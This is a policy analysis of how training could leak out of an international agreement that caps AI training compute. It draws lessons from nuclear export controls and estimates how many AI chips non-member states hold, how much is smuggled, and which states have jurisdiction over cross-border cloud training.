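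Old mining sites could make the middle timetable more common, since they already have large power connections. Philpot reports that listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and similar computing. Paraguay, the United Arab Emirates, Oman and Ethiopia have substantial mining industries, so they may have sites that a developer could convert. But AI data centres need a nearly continuous power supply, while miners can shut down whenever power is short, so the outages that drove miners out of Kazakhstan would be a bigger problem for a training run.

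Developers would have good reason to hurry. At the prices given earlier, 100,000 H100s cost about $3.1 billion. If they last five years, each idle month wastes about $50 million. A developer that expected an agreement might therefore prepare a foreign site before the ban took effect.

Once the cluster was running, it would still depend on suppliers. Meta reported that a training run on 16,384 H100s was interrupted 419 times in 54 days by unexpected faults, and that more than half involved the GPUs. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a fault about every half hour. Most faults would not require a new chip, but without spare parts the cluster would gradually shrink.

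These timetables also apply only if the chips can legally leave. China wanted mining off its territory and did little to stop the machines from going abroad. An AI agreement could register chips and forbid their export, as MIRI's draft would in effect do. If inspectors enforced that rule, companies could not legally move existing chips abroad, however quickly a foreign site became available. The Bitcoin case is therefore good evidence that computing can move within months when hardware can leave freely, but weak evidence about an agreement that controls chips. Johor is a better guide to where companies would put new data centres, and it suggests a delay of years.

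Renting could be faster than either. In November 2022 Hetzner, a German cloud company, shut down servers that operators were using to run Solana, another digital currency network. This took about a fifth of the network offline, measured by the value of the currency behind it. Ju and colleagues estimate that the network regained its earlier spread of operators in about 49 days, because operators could set up the same software on other servers. They needed only ordinary servers, but an AI developer would need tens of thousands of unused, connected AI chips. If a data centre in a non-member state had them, the developer could copy its code and data there and resume training within days or weeks.

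## Nuclear technology from suppliers outside export controls

A ban on exporting AI chips would bind only the suppliers that joined the agreement, and a buyer they refused could try a supplier outside it. Governments have struggled with this problem in nuclear trade for more than fifty years.

States that control nuclear exports worry most about two kinds of plant. An enrichment plant raises the concentration of the uranium isotope that reactors run on, and a reprocessing plant separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both have civilian uses but can also produce material for a bomb. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) calls producing that material the most difficult step in building a bomb.

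### The first supplier rules

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires its members to export nuclear materials and equipment only under safeguards, which are the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check that nobody diverts them to weapons. In 1971 several exporting states formed the Zangger Committee to agree on which goods this covered. Their "trigger list" left out enrichment and reprocessing technology because the treaty article referred only to materials and equipment.

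France, a major exporter that had refused to sign the treaty, was also not on the committee. In March 1974 US officials warned that other suppliers might ignore the list if they expected France to sell the same goods without safeguards, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). A single outside supplier could therefore make the sales that members refused and also weaken the members' own controls.

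Two months later India, which had not signed either, tested a nuclear explosive. It had made the plutonium in a Canadian reactor that used American heavy water, and had built a reprocessing plant with help from American technology. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) describes how India obtained such help by playing suppliers off against each other. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, who led the Indian programme, visited Moscow while the United States was arranging to provide a research reactor. Indian officials later told the Americans what the Soviets could offer. They did much the same with Britain and France, and got a better reactor design and more control over the technology from Britain than France had proposed.

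A supplier that insisted on strict inspections risked losing the contract, so competition led to looser terms as well as more sales. American officials concluded that they would have more influence over India's programme by selling to it than by leaving the market to others.

By the mid-1970s, West Germany was negotiating a large nuclear deal with Brazil, and France hoped to sell reprocessing plants to Pakistan and South Korea. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, arranged confidential talks that began in London in April 1975. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, Canada, France, West Germany and Japan took part, and this group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG).

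West Germany would attend only if all the key suppliers did, and US officials thought Japan was unlikely to join without France. France used this leverage to get assurances that the group would decide by consensus, that its decisions would not affect contracts already signed, and that its meetings would stay confidential. France also resisted a Canadian proposal for full-scope safeguards, under which a buyer must open all its nuclear sites to inspectors, not only those that use imported technology.

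The resulting guidelines called for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, and for safeguards on all exports of goods on the trigger list. They had no legal force and omitted dual-use goods (industrial equipment with both nuclear and ordinary uses), a gap the negotiators knew about. The group stopped meeting in 1978 because its members disagreed about what to do next, and resumed only after the Gulf War revealed how far Iraq's secret weapons programme had advanced. Its members then adopted full-scope safeguards and controls on dual-use goods, some seventeen years after the Indian test. In 2008, at the urging of the United States, they exempted India from the full-scope rule.

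### What changed when France and China joined

*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) lists cases of "sensitive" nuclear assistance, which it defines as helping to design weapons, supplying significant quantities of weapons-grade material, or helping to build enrichment or reprocessing plants. From the late 1950s France gave Israel a reactor, a reprocessing plant and a weapon design, and Israel assembled its first weapon by 1967. France also helped Japan with reprocessing from 1971, Pakistan from 1974 and Taiwan from 1975.

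The clearest change after France joined the talks came in South Korea. The United States persuaded France to withdraw its offer of a reprocessing plant in return for compensation. Canada threatened to withhold reactors, and the United States threatened to end all nuclear trade with South Korea. Before the sale collapsed, US intelligence analysts thought South Korea could have a weapon within ten years. South Korea gave up its weapons effort by 1981.

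The suppliers' agreement alone can hardly explain this result, which Gheorghe treats as a success for their group. South Korea also depended on the United States for defence and finance, and it began to back down in January 1976, the same month the suppliers adopted their guidelines.

The promise to leave signed contracts in place protected France's sale to Pakistan, which France abandoned only in 1978, after American pressure. Kroenig also records that France helped Egypt with reprocessing from 1980, although elsewhere in the article he says that suppliers repeatedly turned Egypt away. French membership probably reduced sensitive sales without ending them at once.

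China remained outside export controls for longer. Between 1981 and 1986 it gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design, and Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant worked. China also helped Algeria and Iran. It was partly motivated by money. In 1979 its cabinet told ministries to start selling surpluses, according to the Congressional Research Service, which prepares reports for the US Congress.

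Kroenig argues in *Exporting the Bomb* that suppliers usually have strategic reasons, such as constraining an enemy. China and Pakistan, for example, had both fought wars against India. A strategic motive makes a sale harder for other states to prevent. The United States could compensate France for a lost contract, but paying a government to abandon a sale is much harder when that government wants its ally to have the technology.

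China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, tightened its export rules in 1997 and entered the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in 2004. According to official US accounts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *China*, the Chinese government has ended its direct involvement in nuclear proliferation, but Chinese entities have continued to supply weapons programmes. China has also kept building power reactors in Pakistan, which does not accept full-scope safeguards. The Washington Times (2026) reports that NSG rules prohibit these projects, while China maintains that an earlier agreement covers them.

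Membership did not reverse earlier transfers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (2025) estimates that Pakistan has about 170 warheads.

### The Khan network

Pakistan became a supplier too, using technology that originated inside the control system. Urenco, founded in 1971 by British, Dutch and West German partners, enriched uranium with gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed. The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for one of its Dutch subcontractors and took centrifuge designs home in 1975. Pakistan had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Khan soon led its enrichment programme. He bought much of the equipment from European companies. British officials discovered in 1978–79 that his buyers were seeking electrical equipment that the suppliers' trigger list did not cover.

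Khan and his partners later used the same contacts to sell nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Kroenig dates these transfers from 1987 to 2002. European middlemen found suppliers, a trading company in Dubai handled shipments and an engineering company in Malaysia made centrifuge parts, so each government could see only part of the trade. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but their laws barely controlled exports or trans-shipment of such goods.

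Libya, the network's most ambitious customer, ordered about 10,000 centrifuges, and estimates of what it paid start at around $100 million. Iran received designs and parts that became the basis of its own enrichment programme, and North Korea received sample machines. Pakistan's government said Khan had acted on his own, but Gheorghe notes that experts doubt this because the government itself had shown interest in exporting centrifuges.

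Intelligence agencies broke up the network after export controls had failed to stop it. American and British agencies had watched it for years. In October 2003 they had a German-owned ship diverted to Italy on its way from Dubai to Libya and found Malaysian-made centrifuge parts on board. Libya renounced its weapons programme that December and gave inspectors documents that exposed other suppliers. In February 2004 Khan confessed on television. Pakistan's president pardoned him but kept him under house arrest.

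Iran and North Korea kept the nuclear technology they had bought from sellers outside the suppliers' group. Gheorghe sees them as exceptions that show how well the group worked, since most other buyers avoided such sellers for fear of American pressure. But the states most willing to buy from them already had poor relations with the United States and less to lose, so a control can deter most buyers and still fail to stop the ones its designers fear most.

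### Security Council Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council responded in April 2004 with Resolution 1540. The Council can bind every UN member, including states that have refused to sign a treaty, so the resolution applied to countries that the NSG's rules did not. Pakistan, which had a temporary seat on the Council, voted for it.

The resolution forbids states from helping non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires states to criminalize attempts by those actors to obtain them. States must also account for and protect related materials, and control their export, transit, trans-shipment and re-export, as well as the financing of that trade. A committee reviews governments' reports, and the Council has extended the committee's mandate to 2032.

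Governments have since closed some of the gaps that Khan used. The United Arab Emirates passed an export control law in 2007 and Malaysia passed one in 2010, both partly because of American pressure. In July 2025, Malaysia used its law to require permits for exporting or trans-shipping American AI chips.

But the resolution requires "appropriate" and "effective" controls without defining either. The committee cannot punish states for having weak laws or not enforcing them, and some governments lack the staff to inspect complex goods. The resolution also targets private networks, so it would have done little to stop deliberate transfers between governments, such as China's to Pakistan.

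### Whether controls slow a determined state

Export controls may only delay a state that can build what others refuse to sell. Researchers disagree about how long the delay is and whether it still matters.

Kroenig used data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 to estimate the effect of sensitive assistance on a country's chance of acquiring nuclear weapons in a given year. After adjusting for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and other factors, he found that the chance was 711% higher, or about eight times as high, for countries that had received such assistance. Suppliers may have helped the countries that were already trying hardest, so he repeated the analysis for only the 18 countries with weapons programmes. Among these, the chance was 338% higher, or a little over four times as high, for countries that had received assistance.

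Both estimates are imprecise because so few countries have built a bomb. Kroenig's standard errors imply 95% intervals of roughly 2 to 28 times for all countries and 1.1 to 17 times for those with programmes. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in this period, and he counts only China, Israel and Pakistan as having received sensitive help. He leaves out India, although Gheorghe considers American reprocessing technology essential to its 1974 test. Industrial capacity had a larger estimated effect than assistance, which suggests that many states with enough industry could build a bomb without help.

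Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, finds that civilian aid, such as training nuclear scientists or supplying ordinary reactors, also makes a country more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually acquire them. If he is right, controls limited to the most sensitive plants come too late, because buyers can gain useful skills from trade that the rules allow.

In Gheorghe's data, seven of the ten countries that have acquired nuclear weapons did so between 1945 and 1974, when suppliers competed freely. Two did so between 1975 and 1990, and only North Korea did between 1991 and 2014. This fits her argument that coordinated suppliers slow proliferation, but other things changed over the same decades. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and many of the countries with the strongest reasons to build a bomb already had one.

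Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) argues that nearly any state can now build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or materials that suppliers could control. He bases this on the history of about twenty national programmes and previously secret American and British studies. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary manufacturing improved. States still need to know how to run a research programme, which may explain the failures of Libya and possibly Iraq. He wants governments to focus on why states seek the bomb.

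Yet the countries that have caused the most concern did not follow the path Kemp describes. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* points out that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea lacked the ability to make centrifuges on their own and relied on foreign procurement. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes an early study by Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission. The study found that even a relatively undeveloped country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant, but would need outside help to do it quickly.

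Kroenig and Kemp also address somewhat different questions. Kroenig estimates how foreign help affected the countries that received it, mostly decades ago, while Kemp asks what a country could do without it today. Foreign supply can save years even where it is not essential. The evidence supports using export controls to gain time, but not relying on them to keep the technology from a determined state permanently.

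### How AI chips compare

Belfield's comparison showed that AI chipmaking depends on far fewer companies than nuclear trade does. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all the leading chips, and ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. A handful of governments could control most advanced chip exports, whereas the NSG now has 48 members, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. But each of those governments would be hard to replace, so one whose companies supply an essential part could demand weaker rules as a condition of joining, as France did in 1975.

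Advanced chips are also much harder to copy than a 1960s centrifuge, and the best ones improve every few years, so a state might still be behind by the time it learned to make today's chips. But Kemp's argument would apply to an agreement with a fixed ceiling on training compute. At 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, a developer could make up for older or slower chips by using more of them. Export controls could therefore keep an outsider from the frontier for longer than they could keep it below a fixed limit. The most likely alternative supplier is China, which already makes AI chips and might sell them for strategic reasons even at a loss.

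The larger difficulty is the number of chips already in use. Gheorghe's study of the nuclear market listed 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. By contrast, Nvidia has sold millions of AI chips, mostly to private companies, and many of them are already outside the states that might join an agreement first. An export ban would not bring those chips back, just as China's later restraint did not undo what it had given Pakistan. The chips could stay useful for years.

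Nuclear suppliers could also sell reactors but refuse to sell enrichment plants, so their customers could have nuclear power without the most sensitive technology. AI chips cannot be separated this way, because the same chips can be used to run models for customers or to train a frontier model. Suppliers would have to limit how many chips a buyer connects, or check what the buyer does with them. If they inspected only the chips they had sold, the buyer could train the restricted model on chips from somewhere else. Early nuclear safeguards had the same weakness.

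## How much computing power non-member states could obtain

Developers in non-member states would need AI chips to take over the training that an agreement stopped. Some chips are already in those states. The rest would have to come from a supply chain that runs through a few states, which could cut off deliveries if they all joined the agreement.

### Who makes AI chips

The supply chain has five main stages:

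| Stage | Leading companies | Chinese alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | SMEE, far behind |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (US) | SMIC |
| Memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT |
| Packaging | TSMC and ASE (Taiwan), Amkor (US) | JCET |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon (US) | Huawei |

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and an EUV machine from ASML costs about $200 million, according to PauseAI's *AI Chip Supply Chain*. American and Japanese companies such as Applied Materials, KLA and Tokyo Electron make much of the other equipment in a chip factory.

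TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips, and American companies have about 85% of the market for chip designs and design software, according to MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map*. China has about 5% of that market.

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Packaging joins the processor and the memory on a single base. According to *AI Chip Components* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, processor wafers, HBM and TSMC's packaging process are the three main production bottlenecks and have all been in short supply since 2023.

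New chip factories take years to build. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concluded in May that chip production had begun to limit the growth of AI computing. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) argues that the shortage gives the United States more leverage. The shortage also makes leakage more likely if members stop buying chips and do not control exports, because buyers elsewhere are already waiting for chips.

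### How US rules cover chips made abroad

Export controls normally apply to goods leaving the country that imposes them. The US foreign direct product rule extends American controls to some goods made entirely abroad if the manufacturer used certain American technology or software, or relied on American equipment for an essential step.

Suppose a company in Singapore designs an AI chip and TSMC makes it in Taiwan for a customer in Beijing. The chip never enters the United States, but the designers probably used American software and TSMC certainly used American machines, so if the chip is powerful enough, the seller needs a US licence to send it to China. A company that sold without a licence would risk fines and losing the American tools, software and servicing it needs to make its next chips.

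The United States applied a version of this rule to Huawei in 2020 and to advanced AI chips for China in 2022. If it joined an agreement on AI, it could use the rule to stop sales by companies in Taiwan or South Korea even if their governments stayed out. That would partly solve the problem that France posed to nuclear suppliers in the 1970s.

But the rule works only on companies that fear losing access to American technology. SMIC uses American machines, so its AI chips can fall under the rule, yet the United States has been unable to stop it from making them for Huawei. Wider use of the rule would give other governments a reason to develop equipment without American parts. And if the United States stayed outside an agreement, no other state could use a rule of similar reach.

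### Where the chips are and who operates them

The best public counts of AI chips come from Epoch AI, which combines company accounts, customs records and analysts' estimates. Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That implies a total of about 20 million. An earlier Epoch count was just over 15 million, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January.

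The total has since grown quickly, by a factor of 2.6 in the year to mid-2026 according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, including about 30 million delivered that year. Quarterly sales have been growing about 2.5 times a year. If that continues, manufacturers would deliver another 75 million in 2027, though this may be too high given how slowly they can add factories.

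About 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States, about 10% to China (including chips made in China), and the other 18% to the rest of the world, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share was 60–63% in each year from 2022 to 2024 and rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that uses Epoch's data.

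Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, wherever it was located. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rented abroad. Many developers own few chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have mostly rented computing power from cloud companies.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines who operates data centres outside the United States, using public information on 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but those projects made up 48% of the total investment value. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of the value was 56%. Chinese companies operated 8% of all the projects, which made up 5% of the total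 value. In 26 countries, American companies were the only operators linked to any recorded investment.

A data centre in a non-member state may therefore have an operator that answers to a member state. If American companies operate about half of the AI computing power outside the United States and China, the US government has some legal authority over roughly 80% of the world total, with 72% on its territory and another 9% abroad. That authority does not guarantee control over the data centres abroad, because a host government could order the operator to keep a data centre running, or seize it.

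The 48% is also a rough figure. Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment value, and they know that Chinese projects are under-reported. They also used investment as a stand-in for computing power, although many of the projects are ordinary data centres with few AI chips.

### Data centres in the Gulf

The Gulf states have money, energy and land, so they are among the most likely places for new data centres outside an agreement. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, the two approvals total up to about 175,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1% of the world total at the time.

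Planned capacity is much larger. G42 is developing a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The 15 million H100-equivalents in Epoch's January count needed a little over 10 gigawatts, so the finished campus could run more than 7 million with chips of similar efficiency, which is more than China has now. But the campus will take years to complete, and the developers will need American approval for most of the chips.

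G42 is building the first large part of the campus, Stargate UAE, but two US companies, OpenAI and Oracle, are due to operate it.

Soliman (2026) argues in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* that clear American security standards will encourage emerging markets to choose American technology over Chinese. Gulf states outside an AI agreement would therefore start with data centres that depend on American chips, spare parts and often American operators. They could keep their existing chips but could not easily replace them.

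### What China makes

Huawei's Ascend chips are China's main alternative to Nvidia's, and SMIC makes their processors. ASML does not ship EUV machines to China, so SMIC uses older equipment and a 7-nanometre process, a generation TSMC introduced in 2018. CNAS estimated in September 2026 that only 26% of the chips SMIC makes this way work, compared with 90% at TSMC, as Heffernan (2026) reports in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. The supply of high-bandwidth memory also limits production, because CXMT makes a recent type only on a small scale so far.

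Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Even if Nvidia had made all 30 million H100-equivalents sold this year, Huawei would produce fewer than 1.2 million. Broadcom, the US company that supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter alone.

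Huawei's output could grow even as it falls as a share of Nvidia's. If Nvidia's output keeps growing 2.5 times a year, 1% of it in 2028 would be about one and a half times as much as 4% in 2026. Huawei's chips also matter more inside China than these comparisons suggest, because in 2025 they overtook Nvidia's as the country's largest source of AI computing power, at least on paper. One Huawei data centre, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

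### What the United States has allowed China to buy

Since 15 January 2026, the US Commerce Department has considered case by case whether to approve applications to sell China Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips. Before that, its default was to refuse them. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed, so it counts as one H100-equivalent.

Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), a company may send China at most half as many units of a given chip as it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must prevent unauthorised remote access. The exporter must also name any remote users who are based in China or seven other places, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there. The department still presumes that it will refuse sales to Chinese-owned data centres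 in other countries.

By May the department had approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million chips requested, according to HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026). It refused applications by ByteDance and Alibaba for more than 1.1 million chips for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) points out that the records mark the licences for China as "Approved, not shipped", so the licences do not show how many chips arrived.

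China's government has also restricted imports of the H200 to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

Nvidia's accounts are hard to reconcile with the larger figure of 600,000 chips. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the three months to 25 October, enough for about 77,000 chips at the H100 price used earlier. Either most of the 600,000 belong to other quarters, or customers had not paid for them, or the reported figure is too high.

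Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped these shipments, without giving a reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. A day earlier, the US government had also restricted sales to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies remote access. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that this restriction could cut Nvidia's data centre sales by $44–62 billion next year, as The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports. That is 1.4–2 million H100-equivalents at the same H100 price, which suggests that Chinese companies' demand for chips abroad is about as large as their entire stock in China a year ago. Nvidia expects to lose no revenue, because other customers are waiting for the chips.

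### How many chips smugglers have brought into China

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of the country's total, which puts that total at around 2 million.

Trade records support the view that smuggling is widespread. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. But countries often record the same trade differently, so smuggling may not explain the whole gap.

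CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* concludes that smuggling significantly undermines American controls. Epoch thinks smuggling has been too small to close much of the gap between Chinese companies and the largest American cloud companies. Both can be right, because a country could remain far behind in total computing power and still have enough for a very large training run. The smuggled chips belong to many buyers, but if one Chinese developer could connect 660,000 H100-equivalents of them and use them for 90 days at 40% utilisation, it could train a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the training compute of GPT-4.

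ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports that two analysts, using different methods, each estimated China's total computing power at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. One added up legal imports, smuggled chips, Chinese production and chips rented abroad, while the other worked out how much computing power China's AI services would need. The match is only limited support for the figure, because the second estimate assumes that 20% of China's chips are working at any given moment. Assuming 10% would nearly double the total, and assuming 30% would cut it by a third. ChinaTalk claims only that the figure is right to within a factor of ten.

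### Pax Silica

Several states that make or host AI chips have begun to coordinate through Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on technology supply chains that started in December 2025. On 15 November 2026, the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners had signed the initiative's San Francisco Declaration, according to VOA (2026).

Among the signatories, South Korea makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, Japan makes equipment and materials for chip factories, and the UK is home to the chip designer Arm. The United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Singapore and India are more important as places for data centres. Australia and Israel also signed.

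They promised to cooperate against theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and to protect the ports, power supplies and networks that the industry needs. The aim is to keep the supply chain under friendly control, and nothing in the reported text limits AI training. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposes "closed, exclusive groupings".

Pax Silica could still become useful to an AI agreement, because its members would already have some practice in tracing chips together. But its signatories don't include the Netherlands and Taiwan, whose companies ASML and TSMC would be the hardest to replace, or Malaysia and Saudi Arabia, which are fast-growing hosts of data centers.

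### Upper bounds for three memberships

The estimates below assume that an agreement takes effect at the start of 2027, when the world has about 50 million H100-equivalents. China would have at most 10% of them, or 5 million. A rough count by source gives a similar ceiling. China had about 2 million at the end of 2025 and could add up to 1.2 million Huawei chips, up to 0.9 million licensed American ones, and perhaps several hundred thousand more from smugglers and smaller Chinese chipmakers. States other than China and the United States would have 18% of the world total, or 9 million.

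The training formula converts these totals into the largest possible run. A million H100-equivalents running for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) at 40% utilisation give:

10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10^27 FLOP

No developer could use all the chips in a group of countries for one run, because the chips belong to different companies and most are in use for other work. A tenth is a more realistic ceiling. For comparison, Google DeepMind, one of the two developers with the most computing power, used between 1 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026). That was 5–12% of the world total.

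| Members | Installed outside | New chips outside in 2027 | 90-day run, all installed chips | 90-day run, a tenth of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and allies, without China | 10 million | 3 million | 3 × 10^28 FLOP | 3 × 10^27 FLOP |
| US and China | 9 million | 1 million if the US rule holds, 11 million or more if it fails | 3 × 10^28 FLOP | 3 × 10^27 FLOP |
| US, China and all main suppliers | 2 million | 0.5 million | 6 × 10^27 FLOP | 6 × 10^26 FLOP |

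**The US and allies, without China.** The allies here include Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. China's 5 million H100-equivalents would be outside the agreement, as would about half of the 9 million in other countries, if allied states have the other half. New deliveries would be small, because members would control every advanced stage of production. On deliberately generous estimates, China might make up to 2 million in 2027, and smuggling might add another million, which is more than Epoch's median estimate of all smuggling up to 2025.

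China would be the main problem under this membership, since it has both capable developers and chips. It may not need to gather more chips for a large training run. ChinaTalk's estimate of demand includes about 128,000 H100-equivalents already reserved for training, which could perform 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

**The US and China.** If only these two countries joined, almost as many chips would remain outside the agreement, but they would be spread over dozens of countries, and American companies operate perhaps half of them. If the United States could make those companies obey the agreement abroad, the number of chips outside it would fall from 9 million to about 4.5 million.

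New deliveries are much harder to predict, because the companies that make the chips would be in non-member states. If the foreign direct product rule worked, TSMC could not supply restricted buyers, and they would get only smuggled chips. If it failed, states other than the two members might receive their usual share of world sales. That share is about 15%, or 11 million H100-equivalents in 2027, assuming that 22% of sales are now outside the United States and China accounts for 7 percentage points of that.

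Non-member states could receive even more chips if members stopped buying for themselves. Sellers would then have to find other buyers for almost 64 million H100-equivalents that would have gone to the United States and China. Running these chips would take more than 40 gigawatts if they were as efficient as those in Epoch's January count, which is eight times the planned size of the Abu Dhabi campus. Non-member states could not build that many data centres in a year, so a shortage of data centres would limit leakage before the supply of chips did.

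**If the United States, China and all the main suppliers joined**, only a few wealthy host countries, such as the Gulf states, would remain outside. The estimate of 2 million chips assumes that these countries have about a fifth of the 9 million chips outside the United States and China. That share is probably too high, because the United States had approved few chips for the Gulf by late 2025. Non-members could get new chips only by smuggling. Smuggling half a million a year would match the top of Epoch's range for China, averaged over about three years, and hiding them would be harder for a small country than for China.

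The one-tenth assumption fits these hosts less well, because a small state may have most of its chips in a few large data centres and could put a bigger share on one project. With half of the 2 million, it could match the run in the first two rows. It would probably have to take over data centres that foreign companies operate, and then run them without engineers or spare parts from abroad.

### How much these estimates could be wrong

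The world total could be a quarter lower if Epoch's January count is more accurate than the later one. China's total could easily be half or twice the estimate. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat their figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because so little information is public. The even split of the remaining chips between allies and other states is an assumption, and changing it to one-third and two-thirds, in either direction, would change the first bound by about 1.5 million.

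Some errors make the bounds too high. Epoch counts chips sold, including some that have since failed or are not yet installed in a data centre. A training run spread over several sites would also lose more time to communication than the 40% utilisation allows for.

Other assumptions make the estimates too low. Epoch compares chips by their speed in 8-bit arithmetic, while the training formula uses the H100's 16-bit speed. A developer that did most of the training in 8-bit arithmetic could get nearly twice as many operations from the same chips. A run could also last longer than 90 days, and better algorithms would let a developer do more with each operation.

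The bounds are therefore accurate to within a factor of two or three at best, which is enough to compare them with the limits in the proposals. A 90-day run at MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP needs only about 320 H100s, so developers in non-member states could exceed that ceiling many times over under any of the three memberships, even if no more chips reached them. A 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 320,000 H100s. Developers in non-member states could probably assemble that many under the first two memberships, but under the third they would have to use an unusually large share of their chips or train for about five months.

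Members could have the most influence over new chip deliveries. Without an agreement, manufacturers might sell more H100-equivalents in 2027 than in all previous years combined, so a group that includes the suppliers would keep far more computing power from non-member states than those states already have. It would need to act early, before more large data centres open there.

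## Where a cross-border cloud training run legally takes place

Counts of chips by country do not show who is using them. A developer in a member state can rent chips in a non-member state without sending anyone there. Suppose that:

- a developer incorporated in state A decides to train a model
- its subsidiary in state B signs the contract
- the cloud company renting out the chips is based in state C
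- the chips are in a data centre in state D
- the finished weights, the model's trained parameters, go to a server in state E

All the computation happens in D. Suppose A has joined an agreement that bans such runs and D has not. If the agreement covers only training on members' territory, the run is legal and counts as leakage. If it also covers members' companies wherever they train, the developer has broken the rules, and A has to find a way to enforce them.

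### Which states could claim the run

International law lets a state regulate conduct to which it has a recognised connection, and more than one state can have such a connection to the same conduct. Richardson and colleagues list the main connections in their study of data centre operators.

**Territory.** A state may regulate what happens within its borders. State D has the strongest claim, because the chips, the building and the power supply are there. But the developer's engineers might write the code and start the run from State A, managers might sign the contract in State B, and someone might copy the weights onto a server in State E. Each of those states can claim jurisdiction over the part that happened in its territory.

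**Nationality.** A state may also regulate its citizens and companies abroad. That gives A a claim over the developer, B over the subsidiary and C over the cloud company. A subsidiary does not usually take its parent company's nationality. In the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, the International Court of Justice treated a company incorporated in Canada as Canadian although most of its shareholders were Belgian. A could therefore forbid the developer to order the run, but it would have a weaker case for regulating the subsidiary directly.

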